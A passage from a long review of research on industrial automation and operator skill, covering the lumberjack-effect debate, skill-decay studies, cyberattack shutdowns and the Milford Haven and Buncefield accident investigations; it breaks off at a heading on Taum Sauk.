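| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Military staff | No difference | No entry | No difference |
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Military staff new to the task | Worse | No entry | No difference |
| French experiment | Mostly engineers | Better | No difference | No difference |
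| Norwegian experiment | Licensed nuclear crews | No difference | No entry | Better |

Jamieson and Skraaning found little support here for the lumberjack effect in complex work. But the effect is mainly a claim about takeover, and the table has only two takeover results, one from air traffic control and one from the six people in France. The table has no takeover result for the pilots, though their trouble with wrong advice about icing roughly fits the effect.

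The Norwegian result for task performance is in the column for routine work. By 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning were treating the same experiment as a test of performance after a failure, and they wrote that it contained no measure of routine performance. Their change of mind shows how hard it is to classify the stuck valve, which was the first point their critics raised.

### Was it a proper test?

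Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 with five objections. They welcomed the experiment and accepted that their meta-analysis had lacked studies of real operators in realistic settings, but they disputed the conclusion that the lumberjack effect had "little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Critics mainly objected that the valve had failed, not the procedure system. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a plant fault that also interrupts the automation is the kind of failure operators face in real plants.

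Both are right about different things. The experiment shows that automating procedures need not make crews worse at handling a broken valve, which is a common fault. It provides little evidence about what happens when crews have relied on an aid for years and it gives them a wrong instruction. The crews could also see the stuck valve during the routine test, before it became dangerous, so the experiment largely left out the surprise that Wickens considers the worst part of a first failure.

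Although routine performance was not measured, the crews' handling of the valve can still be compared across the four degrees of automation. The missing measure does make the effect harder to explain. People come to depend on an aid because it makes ordinary work easier. If the more automated procedures did not do this for the Norwegian crews, the crews had little reason to depend on them, and the lumberjack effect would not predict much harm.

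The measure of situation awareness drew the most criticism. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers scored each rating only as agreeing or disagreeing with experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought the ratings partly measured general knowledge of the plant. Endsley added in 2024 that an operator may understand by the end of a scenario something that was puzzling in the middle of it.

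Skraaning and Jamieson replied that nobody has properly validated any measure of situation awareness for process control. Their questionnaire grew out of an earlier method that tracked whether operators looked at the readings that mattered. In two studies, eye-tracking results had a correlation of about 0.5 in magnitude with results from an established method in which researchers interrupt the simulation to ask questions. They also pointed out that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself counted indirect signs of awareness.

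The last point is fair, but it weakens the meta-analysis more than it strengthens the questionnaire, because the correlations support the eye tracking and not the ratings that replaced it. General knowledge can't easily explain the improvement, since the same operators worked at all four degrees of automation and knew the plant equally well in each. But software that takes the crew through a procedure may show them which readings matter, and they could learn that without knowing the values of those readings at the time. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that automation did not leave crews ignorant of what was going on, but little evidence that it made them more aware.

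Skraaning and Jamieson were right to reject Endsley's further argument that the ranges of uncertainty around the awareness scores overlapped too much for the improvement to be convincing. Every crew worked in every condition, so the differences between crews can be removed from the comparison. Suppose one crew scores 50 with manual procedures and 55 with automated ones, and another scores 80 and 85. The ranges for the two conditions overlap heavily because the crews differ so much, yet both crews improved by five points.

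The number of crews also limits what an experiment can detect. Suppose that the change in response time between two degrees of automation varies from crew to crew with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. An experiment with eight crews would then have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant change only if the true average change were at least about 70 seconds. It would miss an average delay of 40 seconds about two times in three, and that delay could matter a good deal while coolant is escaping.

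Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the original experiment may have been weak in this respect, and added data from two more scenarios in the same series. The larger analysis had a statistical power of 0.94, meaning a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. It again found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). This makes a large effect unlikely in that simulator, but an effect smaller than the one assumed could still exist. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, suggested Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data favour there being no effect. Skraaning and Jamieson were wary, because the answer can depend on what the researcher believed beforehand.

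Endsley also raised the order of the scenarios, since crews that had dealt with one stuck valve would expect another, and this learning could hide an effect of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson had randomized the order of the conditions, which prevents a consistent bias but doesn't remove all the noise. They also reported that the crews did not learn the answer quickly. Some found the block valve, some tried less productive approaches, and some never solved the problem, so the task had not become too easy to show a difference.

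The last objection concerns the operators' own ratings, which Wickens and colleagues thought deserved more weight because the questions dealt directly with the problems the lumberjack effect describes. Loft agreed, because experts often know when a way of working would leave them too little capacity for an emergency. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the lumberjack effect does not predict how people feel, and that the crews might have disliked the software because it was new.

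The ratings were among the clearest results of the experiment. The degree of automation accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in how well operators thought they cooperated with the software, and about 20 per cent of the variation in their ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties. These ratings aren't evidence of worse performance, because a crew can feel out of touch with the plant and still close the valve in time. They might be an early sign of it, since the scenarios lasted hours at most and crews could make up for poor contact with the plant by trying harder. However, workload ratings didn't change, so they don't support the idea that crews were making an extra effort.

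Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question was still open for real plants. Skraaning and Jamieson have continued to argue that the lumberjack effect is a universal prediction, and that its absence from realistic experiments is therefore enough to cast doubt on it. An effect can hold on average across many tasks despite some exceptions, but that average is little use to a designer who doesn't know which tasks are the exceptions.

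### Kinds of automation failure

The argument about the valve widened in 2024, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published 15 commentaries on Skraaning and Jamieson's article about automation failure. The article had sorted automation failures into three types, with a fourth group for mistakes by people and organisations.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
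| Elementary failure | One automatic function stops working | The level controller loses power |
| Systemic failure | Connected equipment or hidden logic misleads the automation, or conditions are outside its design | The sensor sticks and the controller keeps filling the tank |
| Breakdown in interaction | The design doesn't suit the people who have to use it | The controller changes mode and the screen doesn't show it |
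| Slip or misconception | People use the automation wrongly, perhaps because of poor training or excessive workload | Nobody switches the controller back on after maintenance |

Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers mostly use sudden, unexplained losses of automation in experiments and neglect the systemic failures seen in serious accidents. The stuck relief valve fits the systemic type best, because the procedure system was intact but still could not continue.

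Loft pointed out that the types of failure overlap. A controller with a programming error and one that gives unreliable advice may look the same to an operator. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had grouped failures by how they arise, not by their effect on people. That is reasonable for designing experiments, but it leaves out the effect on people, which is what matters for severity. Endsley's most useful criticism was that nobody had shown that operators respond differently to each type.

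A controller that relies on a stuck sensor may be harder for an operator to deal with than one that has lost power. The operator can see at once that a controller has lost power and start working the valve by hand, but with a stuck sensor must first notice that a normal-looking screen is wrong. If failures like the stuck sensor are much worse, experiments that switch the automation off would underestimate the harm. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted that the evidence was missing and reported that experiments on systemic failures were under way at Halden.

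Some of Endsley's other criticisms were weaker. She objected that the scheme didn't separate causes from effects, but a classification doesn't have to. She also objected that it blamed operators, but most of the entries in the fourth group already referred to things like inadequate training, fatigue and company policy. Skraaning and Jamieson did reword some of them after Erin Chiou, another commentator, raised a similar concern.

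The best evidence in the exchange came from road vehicles, since no comparable count exists for industry. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and could classify the failures in 93 of them under the scheme. In 82 of these, the car entered an unexpected or hidden mode, which is a failure of the third type. Only two studies used systemic failures. These counts support the complaint that experiments lack variety, but contradict the suggestion that nearly all of them use a plain loss of function.

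Loft also criticised laboratory studies, including his own, because the automation in them usually fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability depended on circumstances, and experienced people could predict when they would have to step in. An operator who knows that a level sensor tends to stick in freezing weather can watch it closely on cold nights and mostly ignore it in summer. If such patterns are common in plants, experiments with random failures underestimate how well professionals would perform at work. Knowing the patterns wouldn't help with a failure that nobody has seen before.

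Roth, another commentator, described how automatic systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant interacted in ways that led to different outcomes in similar units during the same disaster. Xing and Hughes Green, writing about nuclear regulation in the United States, shared the concern that experiments on simple tasks generally don't predict how people will work with automation in complex plants. Mumaw, who had led the field studies of monitoring, thought the profession should worry less about defining failures and more about whether displays show what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson called this too narrow, because designers need to know which failures keep happening before they can decide what to display.

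None of the 15 commentaries defended the usual laboratory failures as representative of real ones. This agreement is useful because it included both people who accept the lumberjack effect and people who doubt it. But it does not show that the effect disappears with realistic failures, and very few experiments have tested this so far.

### Whether students can stand in for operators

Licensed crews are expensive and hard to recruit, so most research will continue to use students. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has examined what student participants are useful for. For *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (2023), Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues taught university students to act as reactor operators on simplified control panels. An experimenter played the senior operator and gave instructions, and the students carried them out and reported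 back.

The students' tasks were to check the state of a piece of equipment, watch a reading to detect changes, or operate a control. Detection was always the most difficult and produced the highest workload, on both a desktop computer and a touchscreen. The researchers left out tasks that required an understanding of how the plant works, because the students didn't have it.

A third experiment used former operators and restored the panels to their full complexity. Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments*, report that workload and performance showed trends similar to those in the earlier work. In a fourth experiment, 48 former operators worked in crews of two, following an emergency procedure with an experimenter in charge. Nine crews used a touchscreen simulator, and 15 used a full-scale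 one with real switches and gauges. The researchers concluded that findings from the digital simulator carry over to the older kind of control room, with conditions.

Students therefore seem to be adequate substitutes for professional operators in finding out which tasks are demanding, provided that somebody tells them what to do. But similar trends do not imply similar performance, since both groups may find detection the hardest task while one misses twice as many signals as the other. The tasks on which the groups agree are also the ones that depend least on experience. Taking over from failed automation usually means working out what has gone wrong, and the commission's researchers excluded that kind of thinking from the student experiments.

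It is hard to guess whether experiments on students overstate or understate the problem among professionals. Professionals know more about the plant, which should help them diagnose faults and recognise bad advice, but they have also had longer to learn that the automation is nearly always right. The field studies suggest they watch more intelligently than students, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as beginners. An experiment could give students and licensed crews the same aid, let it fail once without warning and compare them, but the students would need months of training before they could do the job.

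The commission has since studied automation. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust* (2025), had participants play reactor operators in three-person crews carrying out emergency procedures. In one arrangement, the software acted only after the operator agreed, and in the other, it acted unless the operator objected.

The second arrangement sped up responses in some situations, but it did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios it increased both workload and felt time pressure, especially on the simpler tasks. Operators who can only object have to keep up with the software, because it does not wait for their agreement. Trust in the software did not differ overall between the two arrangements. People's prior expectations of automation were a better guide to how they would use it.

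Using former operators also makes the results harder to interpret. The 48 in the fourth experiment were employees and trainees of the commission, with an average age of 52. They had worked in the control rooms of power stations or naval reactors, but none still did. If former operators perform worse than serving ones, lost practice could be the reason. If they perform as well, the task may not have required practice. The commission did not compare the two groups, so its experiments can't separate the effect of career experience from the effect of lost practice.

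## Skill loss: retention experiments and workplace studies

People use the word "deskilling" for three different things. An operator who filled tanks by hand for ten years may get worse at it after five years of watching a control loop do the job. An operator hired after the automation may never learn to fill a tank by hand. Owners may also redesign the job so that it needs less skill, for example by employing someone only to acknowledge alarms and telephone a technician.

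Bainbridge predicted both that operators would lose their skills and that newcomers would never gain them, but most experiments have tested only the loss. Researchers can measure skill loss by testing the same people before and after a period without practice, and a refresher course may reverse it. Newcomers need the full training. Redesigning a job to require less skill is partly a decision about wages and control, which is how the American writer Harry Braverman treated it in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Such a redesign need not make failures worse if someone else on the site can still do the skilled work and gets there in time.

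### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles. In a typical study, people learned a task, took a test, and took it again after a period without doing the task. The researchers expressed each loss in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of one standard deviation leaves the average person at a level that 84 per cent of the group beat at the end of training. The table shows the 178 results in the main analysis.

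| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

The table shows less forgetting after two months than after two days, probably because researchers used different tasks for different intervals, which mixes the effect of time with the effect of the task. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year, the gaps most like an operator's wait for a serious failure. About 88 per cent of the results come from laboratories.

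People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15 standard deviations), than on physical ones (0.75). The loss was 1.00 when researchers scored accuracy and only 0.32 when they scored speed. An out-of-practice operator may therefore still turn a valve quickly but be worse at working out which valve to turn. The setting may also matter. The average loss was 0.94 when the second test took place in conditions like those of the training and 2.07 when it did not, though the second figure comes from only four results. The larger loss is still a concern for operators who train in a quiet simulator and may need the skill at night with fifty alarms sounding.

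A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement, and treated time as a continuous quantity. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months on measures of accuracy, 13 months on measures of speed, and 11 months on mixed measures. If the loss continued at a constant rate, the gains in accuracy would be gone after 13 months and the gains in speed after 26. Tatel's dissertation on nearly the same data, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), similarly estimated that people lose their initial gains 1 to 2.5 years after training.

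These losses are far slower than the earlier ones. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month, or one standard deviation a year, whereas Arthur and colleagues found a loss of that size within a week. The choice of skills probably explains much of the difference. Tatel counted only tests in which people had to perform an action, such as inserting a breathing tube, and excluded tests of reciting or recognising the steps. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a study of workplace-related training, also found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, again with no clear linear relationship to the time without practice.

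By the 2025 estimate, a plant that wants its operators to keep at least three quarters of the accuracy they gained in training would have to repeat the training roughly every three months, even if each refresher restored the full gain. Operators who take over once in ten years, as in the earlier worked example, would have none of that gain left at each takeover.

These studies overstate skill loss for people with long experience, because most participants had learned their task in hours or days. Earlier reviewers thought that practising well beyond the point of competence best prevented forgetting. Arthur and colleagues could barely test this, since only 30 of their results recorded the amount of extra practice, and it varied little. Ten years of working valves by hand surely protects an operator's skill better than two hours of training, but these studies don't show how much better.

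There is little industrial evidence on veteran operators, but there is some from aviation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted how well they flew a precise manual approach better than total flying experience did. This suggests that a long career does not make up for a lack of recent practice. The paper also cites simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation kept their aircraft-handling skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, which agrees with the difference between physical and cognitive tasks.

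### Starting up a simulated plant after two weeks

Starting up a plant is a good test of skill fading, because it is difficult and operators of a continuous process may do it only once a year. Annette Kluge and her colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany have studied how this skill fades, using a simulated plant that separates waste water into fresh water and gas. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018), 240 engineering students learned the start-up in one two-hour session.

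The basic procedure has 13 steps. The operator sets a flow of 500 litres an hour, switches off an automatic control on one valve, opens another, waits until a tank holds more than 200 litres, opens the next valve, and so on until the heater and the separating column are running. A student who did this correctly in the three minutes allowed would produce at least 200 litres of purified gas.

Each of three experiments had 80 students and used a different version of the start-up task. In the first, the steps always came in the same order. In the second, the students also had to read two temperatures near the end and choose between two sets of further steps. In the third, they had to keep another tank within limits while carrying out the 13 steps. All the students had to start the plant without the manual before training ended. The results exclude those who could not reach a minimum output, leaving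 226 of the 240.

Two weeks later, the students tried again. Among those who had done nothing in between, average output fell by 75 per cent in the first version (from 337 litres to 83), 95 per cent in the second (from 396 to 19) and 91 per cent in the third (from 490 to 44).

Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four attempts at the end of training with the first attempt two weeks later, which makes the loss look larger than it was. In a real takeover, though, the first attempt is the one that matters. Output also falls faster than memory, because each step of a start-up depends on the earlier ones, and one forgotten valve can leave every later tank empty. The students without a refresher made between 11 and 27 per cent of the possible mistakes at the end of training and between 53 and 67 per cent two weeks later, so they still remembered a fair amount of the procedure, but too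 little to run the plant.

The losses varied widely between people. In the first version, some of the students without a refresher produced nothing, while at least one produced about 300 litres, close to the group's average after training. A plant that measured only its operators' average performance would not know whether the operator on shift during a failure had kept the skill.

### Practice, tests and mental rehearsal

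The other students had a refresher of about half an hour, one week after training. One group practised by starting the plant four times with the manual beside them. A second group took a test in which they started the plant once without the manual, after the experimenter told them that a small town's water supply depended on the start-up. The third group rehearsed mentally, without touching the simulator. They put the steps in order, looked for errors in a faulty sequence and labelled the valves on a picture of the plant. The table gives the results a week after the refresher.

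| Refresher | Litres produced, fixed order | Litres, order depending on temperature | Litres, two tasks at once | Share of possible mistakes, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 19 | 44 | 61% |
| Practice | 207 | 106 | 294 | 32% |
| Test | 135 | 160 | 159 | 49% |
| Mental rehearsal | 113 | 1 | 157 | 48% |

Refreshers reduced mistakes, and practice reduced them most. Tests and mental rehearsal led to about the same number of mistakes overall, but their output differed in the second version, where students who had rehearsed the steps on paper produced almost nothing. In that version, the three refreshers together were not significantly better than none. Practice had its clearest advantage in output when students had to do two things at once, perhaps because people can't learn to divide their attention by putting steps in order.

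Psychologists have often found that people remember school material better after taking a test on it than after studying it again. Testing did not have that advantage here. The comparison was uneven, since the practice group started the plant four times and the test group once, but each session took about half an hour, and training managers have limited time. Frank and Kluge suggest that a skill test might still be the most worthwhile choice because it takes less time. Their results give more reason to choose practice at a plant where avoiding mistakes is the main concern.

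Practice did not completely restore the skill. In the first version, students who had practised still produced 37 per cent less than at the end of training. The shortfall was 72 per cent in the second version and 33 per cent in the third. However, they had only one half-hour practice session and were novices. Frank and Kluge expect work experience to slow forgetting a little, and they limit their conclusions to gaps of some weeks.

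The students also had to check the level of one tank every 50 seconds during the start-up. In the first version, those without a refresher made on average about 1.9 of the three checks after training and 0.3 two weeks later. People struggling to remember the next step had little attention left for anything else. *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in a similar simulation were again significantly worse after two weeks if they had no refresher. Social stress reduced their monitoring but not their output. An operator in an emergency is likely to be rusty and under pressure, and so might complete the main procedure but miss a second fault.

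Tests in industry are fewer and smaller. In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) gave 24 trainee chemical technicians a refresher on emergency tasks in virtual reality, and the trainees made fewer errors and responded faster. A second trial, with 45 people, used short game-like sessions at work to refresh teamwork. Participants rated both kinds of training well. Trainees are closer to real operators than engineering students are, but they have not spent years in automated work, during which their skills could fade.

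The best kind of refresher may depend on the worker's experience. A review of research in high-risk industries found that even modest refreshers, such as watching a video of the task, can help (Ruhr University Bochum, 2022). Less experienced staff gained more from doing the task than from going over it in their heads. This fits the simulator results, since all those students were beginners. Veterans might get more out of a video because they remember more of the task.

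### Skill in factories and offices

Workplace studies have mostly described what skill consists of and have seldom tested how much of it workers retained. The psychologist Edward Crossman studied British process plants in the 1950s. His *Automation and Skill* (1960) treated the operator's work as chiefly mental: noticing signs, predicting how the process would respond, knowing what each control does, and deciding. In a laboratory experiment, Crossman and J. E. Cooke had people control the temperature of a container of water. Beginners made the temperature swing, as did the inexperienced operators Bainbridge described.

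That experiment shows why an operator's skill is easy to lose without anyone noticing. To avoid the swings, an operator must predict the water's temperature some minutes ahead, and one who only watches the temperature doesn't need to make that prediction. Crossman's factory work established what skills operators would need in a takeover, but he did not follow them for years to see whether they kept those skills.

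In the early 1980s, Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard, studied American pulp and paper mills. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes operators moving from the machinery to control rooms with computer screens. They had previously judged the process by the feel and smell of the pulp or the sound of a boiler. One operator, who used to tell how a furnace was burning from the colour of the fire, felt further from the job than ever after the computers came.

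Zuboff distinguished these bodily skills from what she called intellective skills, the ability to reason about a process from numbers on a screen. Two of the mills were older plants changing over to computers, and their operators had first learned at the machine. A third was new and highly automated, and many of its operators knew the process mainly through data. The older mills give evidence about experienced operators losing contact with their skills, and the new one about operators who acquired different skills. Zuboff thought the outcome depended heavily on whether managers let operators explore and learn from the data. She relied on interviews and observation, and never measured whether either group could run a mill by hand.

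In a more recent German study, *Kompetent für den Ernstfall?!* ("Competent in an emergency?!"), Conein, Felkl and Blum (2025) interviewed 21 people from chemical and pharmaceutical production and surveyed 50 workers and 160 managers. The interviewees described rare events that had surprised them, such as a robot that lost track of its position and drove into the machine bed, and a pump that the control system showed as running when it was not. Some met such events several times a year and others about once every five years.

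About half of the respondents said their work included rare, unplanned events. Of these, 65 per cent of workers and 68 per cent of managers said that they or a colleague had at some point not known immediately what to do. The workers' figure represents only about 17 people, and the researchers had hoped for 700 responses in total. People who had struggled with such an event may also have been more likely to respond. Not knowing what to do is also a poor measure of forgetting, because the worker may never have learned the right response, or the fault might have puzzled anyone.

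One of the interviewed workers did describe forgetting, and said that knowledge of such rare events was still there but buried deep. Frank and Kluge explain fading with a similar theory, in which learned skills remain in long-term memory but people lose access to them as newer knowledge competes. If so, a rusty operator needs time and reminders more than retraining. Colleagues can sometimes provide the reminders. The worker said that the crew would try to bring the memory back together, which is much easier if they have an hour to respond to a failure rather than two minutes.

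The best-documented case of a whole group losing a skill to automation comes from an accounting company. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied the company, which had withdrawn its software for fixed-asset accounting, the tracking of how buildings and equipment lose value over the years. This work is intricate because the accounts and the tax forms follow different rules. According to a longer study of the case, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), the company had nearly 1,000 employees and had used the software for seven years. It dropped the program to simplify its computer systems, and only then found that its accountants had forgotten how to do the work without it.

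The researchers were asking accountants about automation in general, and learned of the skill loss by accident when three experienced accountants said they were struggling. They eventually held 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers and the software's supplier. The staff regained the skill laboriously, by doing the work. When a program makes a hard task easy, people no longer have a reason to keep understanding the task, and the firm then depends more on the program. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* concludes that neither workers nor managers may notice the loss.

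This is strong evidence that experienced people can lose a skill together without knowing it, although it rests on their own recollections and not on tests. The consequences could be worse in a plant, because the accountants had time to relearn and a late depreciation figure isn't a physical danger. They could also be milder, because a plant usually has alarms, drills and start-ups that would expose some of the loss earlier.

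Gan and Gan report a study at several colonoscopy clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Afterwards, doctors working without AI found such growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could account for some of the fall. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on office work, programming and writing, and warn that people who learn a task with AI may never build the skills they would need to check it. Gan and Gan also calculate, with invented figures, what could happen when an organisation relies on an automatic checker. The most informative checker raised detection of errors from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it worked, but the organisation then stopped routine practice. When that checker first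 failed, staff caught 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75.0 per cent when the least informative checker first failed.

### Plants forced back to manual running

Companies rarely switch off their automation to see whether people can manage without it, but cyberattacks have occasionally shut it down. These shutdowns are only rough natural experiments, since nobody chose the plants for comparison or measured anyone's skill. Even so, they show what work people could still do by hand.

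On 23 December 2015, an attack on three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews at the substations closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within one to six hours. Kim Zetter reported in Wired that more than two months later the control centres were still not fully working. At 16 substations, workers had to operate the breakers on site because the equipment no longer responded to remote commands.

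The distributors therefore ran part of their networks by hand for months, relying on their field crews' knowledge. This was possible because the breakers still had manual controls, which many American networks lack, as Zetter noted. The crews also had a fairly simple task, at sites they knew, on a network that already had no power. We can therefore learn little from their success about whether an operator could take over a process that is going wrong and diagnose it. The case does show that owners can make manual work impossible by the equipment they choose, however skilled their staff are.

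Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, lost much of its computer network to a cyberattack in March 2019. Its smelters kept up normal production with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into shapes for customers ran at about half its capacity in the first days and at 70 to 80 per cent a week after the attack, except for a unit making building components, which had almost stopped. Hydro estimated that the first full week cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales and margins in that division.

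The BBC reported that long-retired workers returned at some sites to help colleagues work by the old manual methods. This is the clearest industrial example of what worried Bainbridge, a reserve of skill held by people who learned the work before automation. It supports the view that skills practised for years can survive a long gap, at least well enough to be useful when workers have days to respond. It is unclear from the reports whether the younger workers had forgotten the manual methods or never learned them.

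Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, had much less to fall back on. It shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the start of September 2025 and stopped making cars. It normally made about 1,000 a day. It began a phased restart on 8 October, more than five weeks later. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations.

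The carmaker's stoppage does not show that its staff had lost more skill than Hydro's. People still fit many of a car's parts by hand, and they had presumably not forgotten how in a month. But each car on the line needs its own combination of parts, which suppliers must deliver in the right order, and computers hold that information. Without it, a worker who can fit a door doesn't know which door to fit. No retired employee could have remembered the day's orders, whereas a smelter makes much the same metal every day. Practising manual skills would do little to shorten a stoppage at this kind of factory. Printed orders or a separate copy of the production schedule would probably do more.

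## What accident investigations found

When cyberattackers shut down a plant's automation, everyone knows it has stopped. In many serious accidents, though, the automation is still running on wrong information or facing an upset it can't handle. Official investigators have reconstructed four such accidents in detail. In each one, a vessel took in more liquid than it let out, like the overflowing water tank but on a larger and more dangerous scale.

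### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire in the unit that distilled crude oil, and staff shut the unit down. By the end of the morning, they had also shut down the cracking plant it supplied, except for the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. An explosion followed about five hours after the trouble began. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, attributes the explosion to a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems.

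A malfunction had closed the outlet valve of one vessel, but the control system showed the valve as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which leads to the flare, a burner for unwanted gas. The drum that catches liquid on the way to the flare could not handle that much, and its outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and ignited about 110 metres away. The accident injured 26 people. The explosion had disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they lasted until Tuesday evening.

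The operators could have detected the closed valve only by noticing that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it. HSE found that the screens gave no overview of the process, and that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. They had hours to respond, far longer than Bainbridge thought an operator needs to work out what a plant is doing, but extra time doesn't help much when one of the readings operators rely on is false.

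An operator who closed and opened that valve by hand would have known its position, so manual control would have prevented this error. But HSE also criticised poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when the staff should have shut it down. A crew working by hand could have made the same mistakes. Shutting down would have stopped the flow into the vessel even if nobody had discovered the closed valve.

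### Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began filling Tank 912 at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. The tank could hold 6 million litres of petrol. An automatic gauge measured the level, displayed it in the control room and operated three alarms at successively higher levels. An independent high-level switch, set above all three alarms, should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm.

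The COMAH Competent Authority, made up of the two government agencies that regulate such sites, published *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes, after the criminal trials. The tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 on Sunday morning. Petrol kept flowing in, but the screen showed a steady level, and none of the three alarms could sound because they all depended on the gauge. The imaginary water tank with its sensor stuck at 60 per cent fails in the same way.

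The independent switch did not work either. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position after a test, but the manufacturer had not explained this to the installer or the depot. The installer's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. The tank therefore had no working trip, and nobody at the depot knew.

At 5:37, petrol began to pour from vents in the roof. There was no wind, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public saw the cloud and alerted the staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. The alarm started the firewater pump, and a spark from it probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The fire spread to over 20 tanks and burned for five days.

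According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, the Buncefield explosion left 43 people with minor injuries, and about 2,000 had to leave the area. Nobody died, probably because it happened so early on a Sunday. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion, which made the explosion Britain's costliest industrial disaster.

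The depot's operators, whom it called supervisors, had about two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the tank overflowing. The pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour before a late increase. At that rate, the tank would have taken in about 1.4 million litres in that time, nearly a quarter of its capacity. But the supervisors had only one screen for all the tanks and could see only one tank fully at a time. The window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

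They also had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline, which people elsewhere controlled. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. The screen had an emergency stop button, but nobody had connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop the pipeline, they would have had to telephone another terminal or use an emergency call point on the neighbouring site.

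The Buncefield supervisors routinely waited for an alarm before acting, although they had plenty of evidence that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August. They sometimes used a small alarm clock as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full, and one of them had asked for a second high-level switch. They depended on a gauge they distrusted because they had no practical alternative, whereas people who distrusted the automation in the pasteurisation experiments could run the plant by hand.

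Their managers bore more of the responsibility. The depot's defect log omitted most of the 14 failures, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. The investigators found that the depot relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action.

Even a working switch might not have been enough. A gauge that sticks 14 times in a little over three months will stick about 50 times a year. If one time in ten this happens during a delivery and nobody notices before the tank is full, the switch has to act five times a year. A SIL 2 trip may fail as often as once in 100 demands, so the tank could still overflow once every 20 years, which is a poor record for a depot with many tanks beside an industrial estate.

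A manual depot might have done better that night, because someone lowering a measuring tape into the tank every hour would have found the level rising. Over the years, though, it would probably have done worse. The amount of fuel passing through the depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and supervisors sometimes worked 84 hours in a week. Staff that busy and tired would have missed some measurements.

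Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes* reports that the board overseeing the investigation demanded more automation, specifically overfill protection that stops the supply automatically and is fully independent of the gauge. Tank 912 was supposed to have had this protection already, so the recommendation helps only if somebody checks that the equipment works.

### Taum Sauk, 2005

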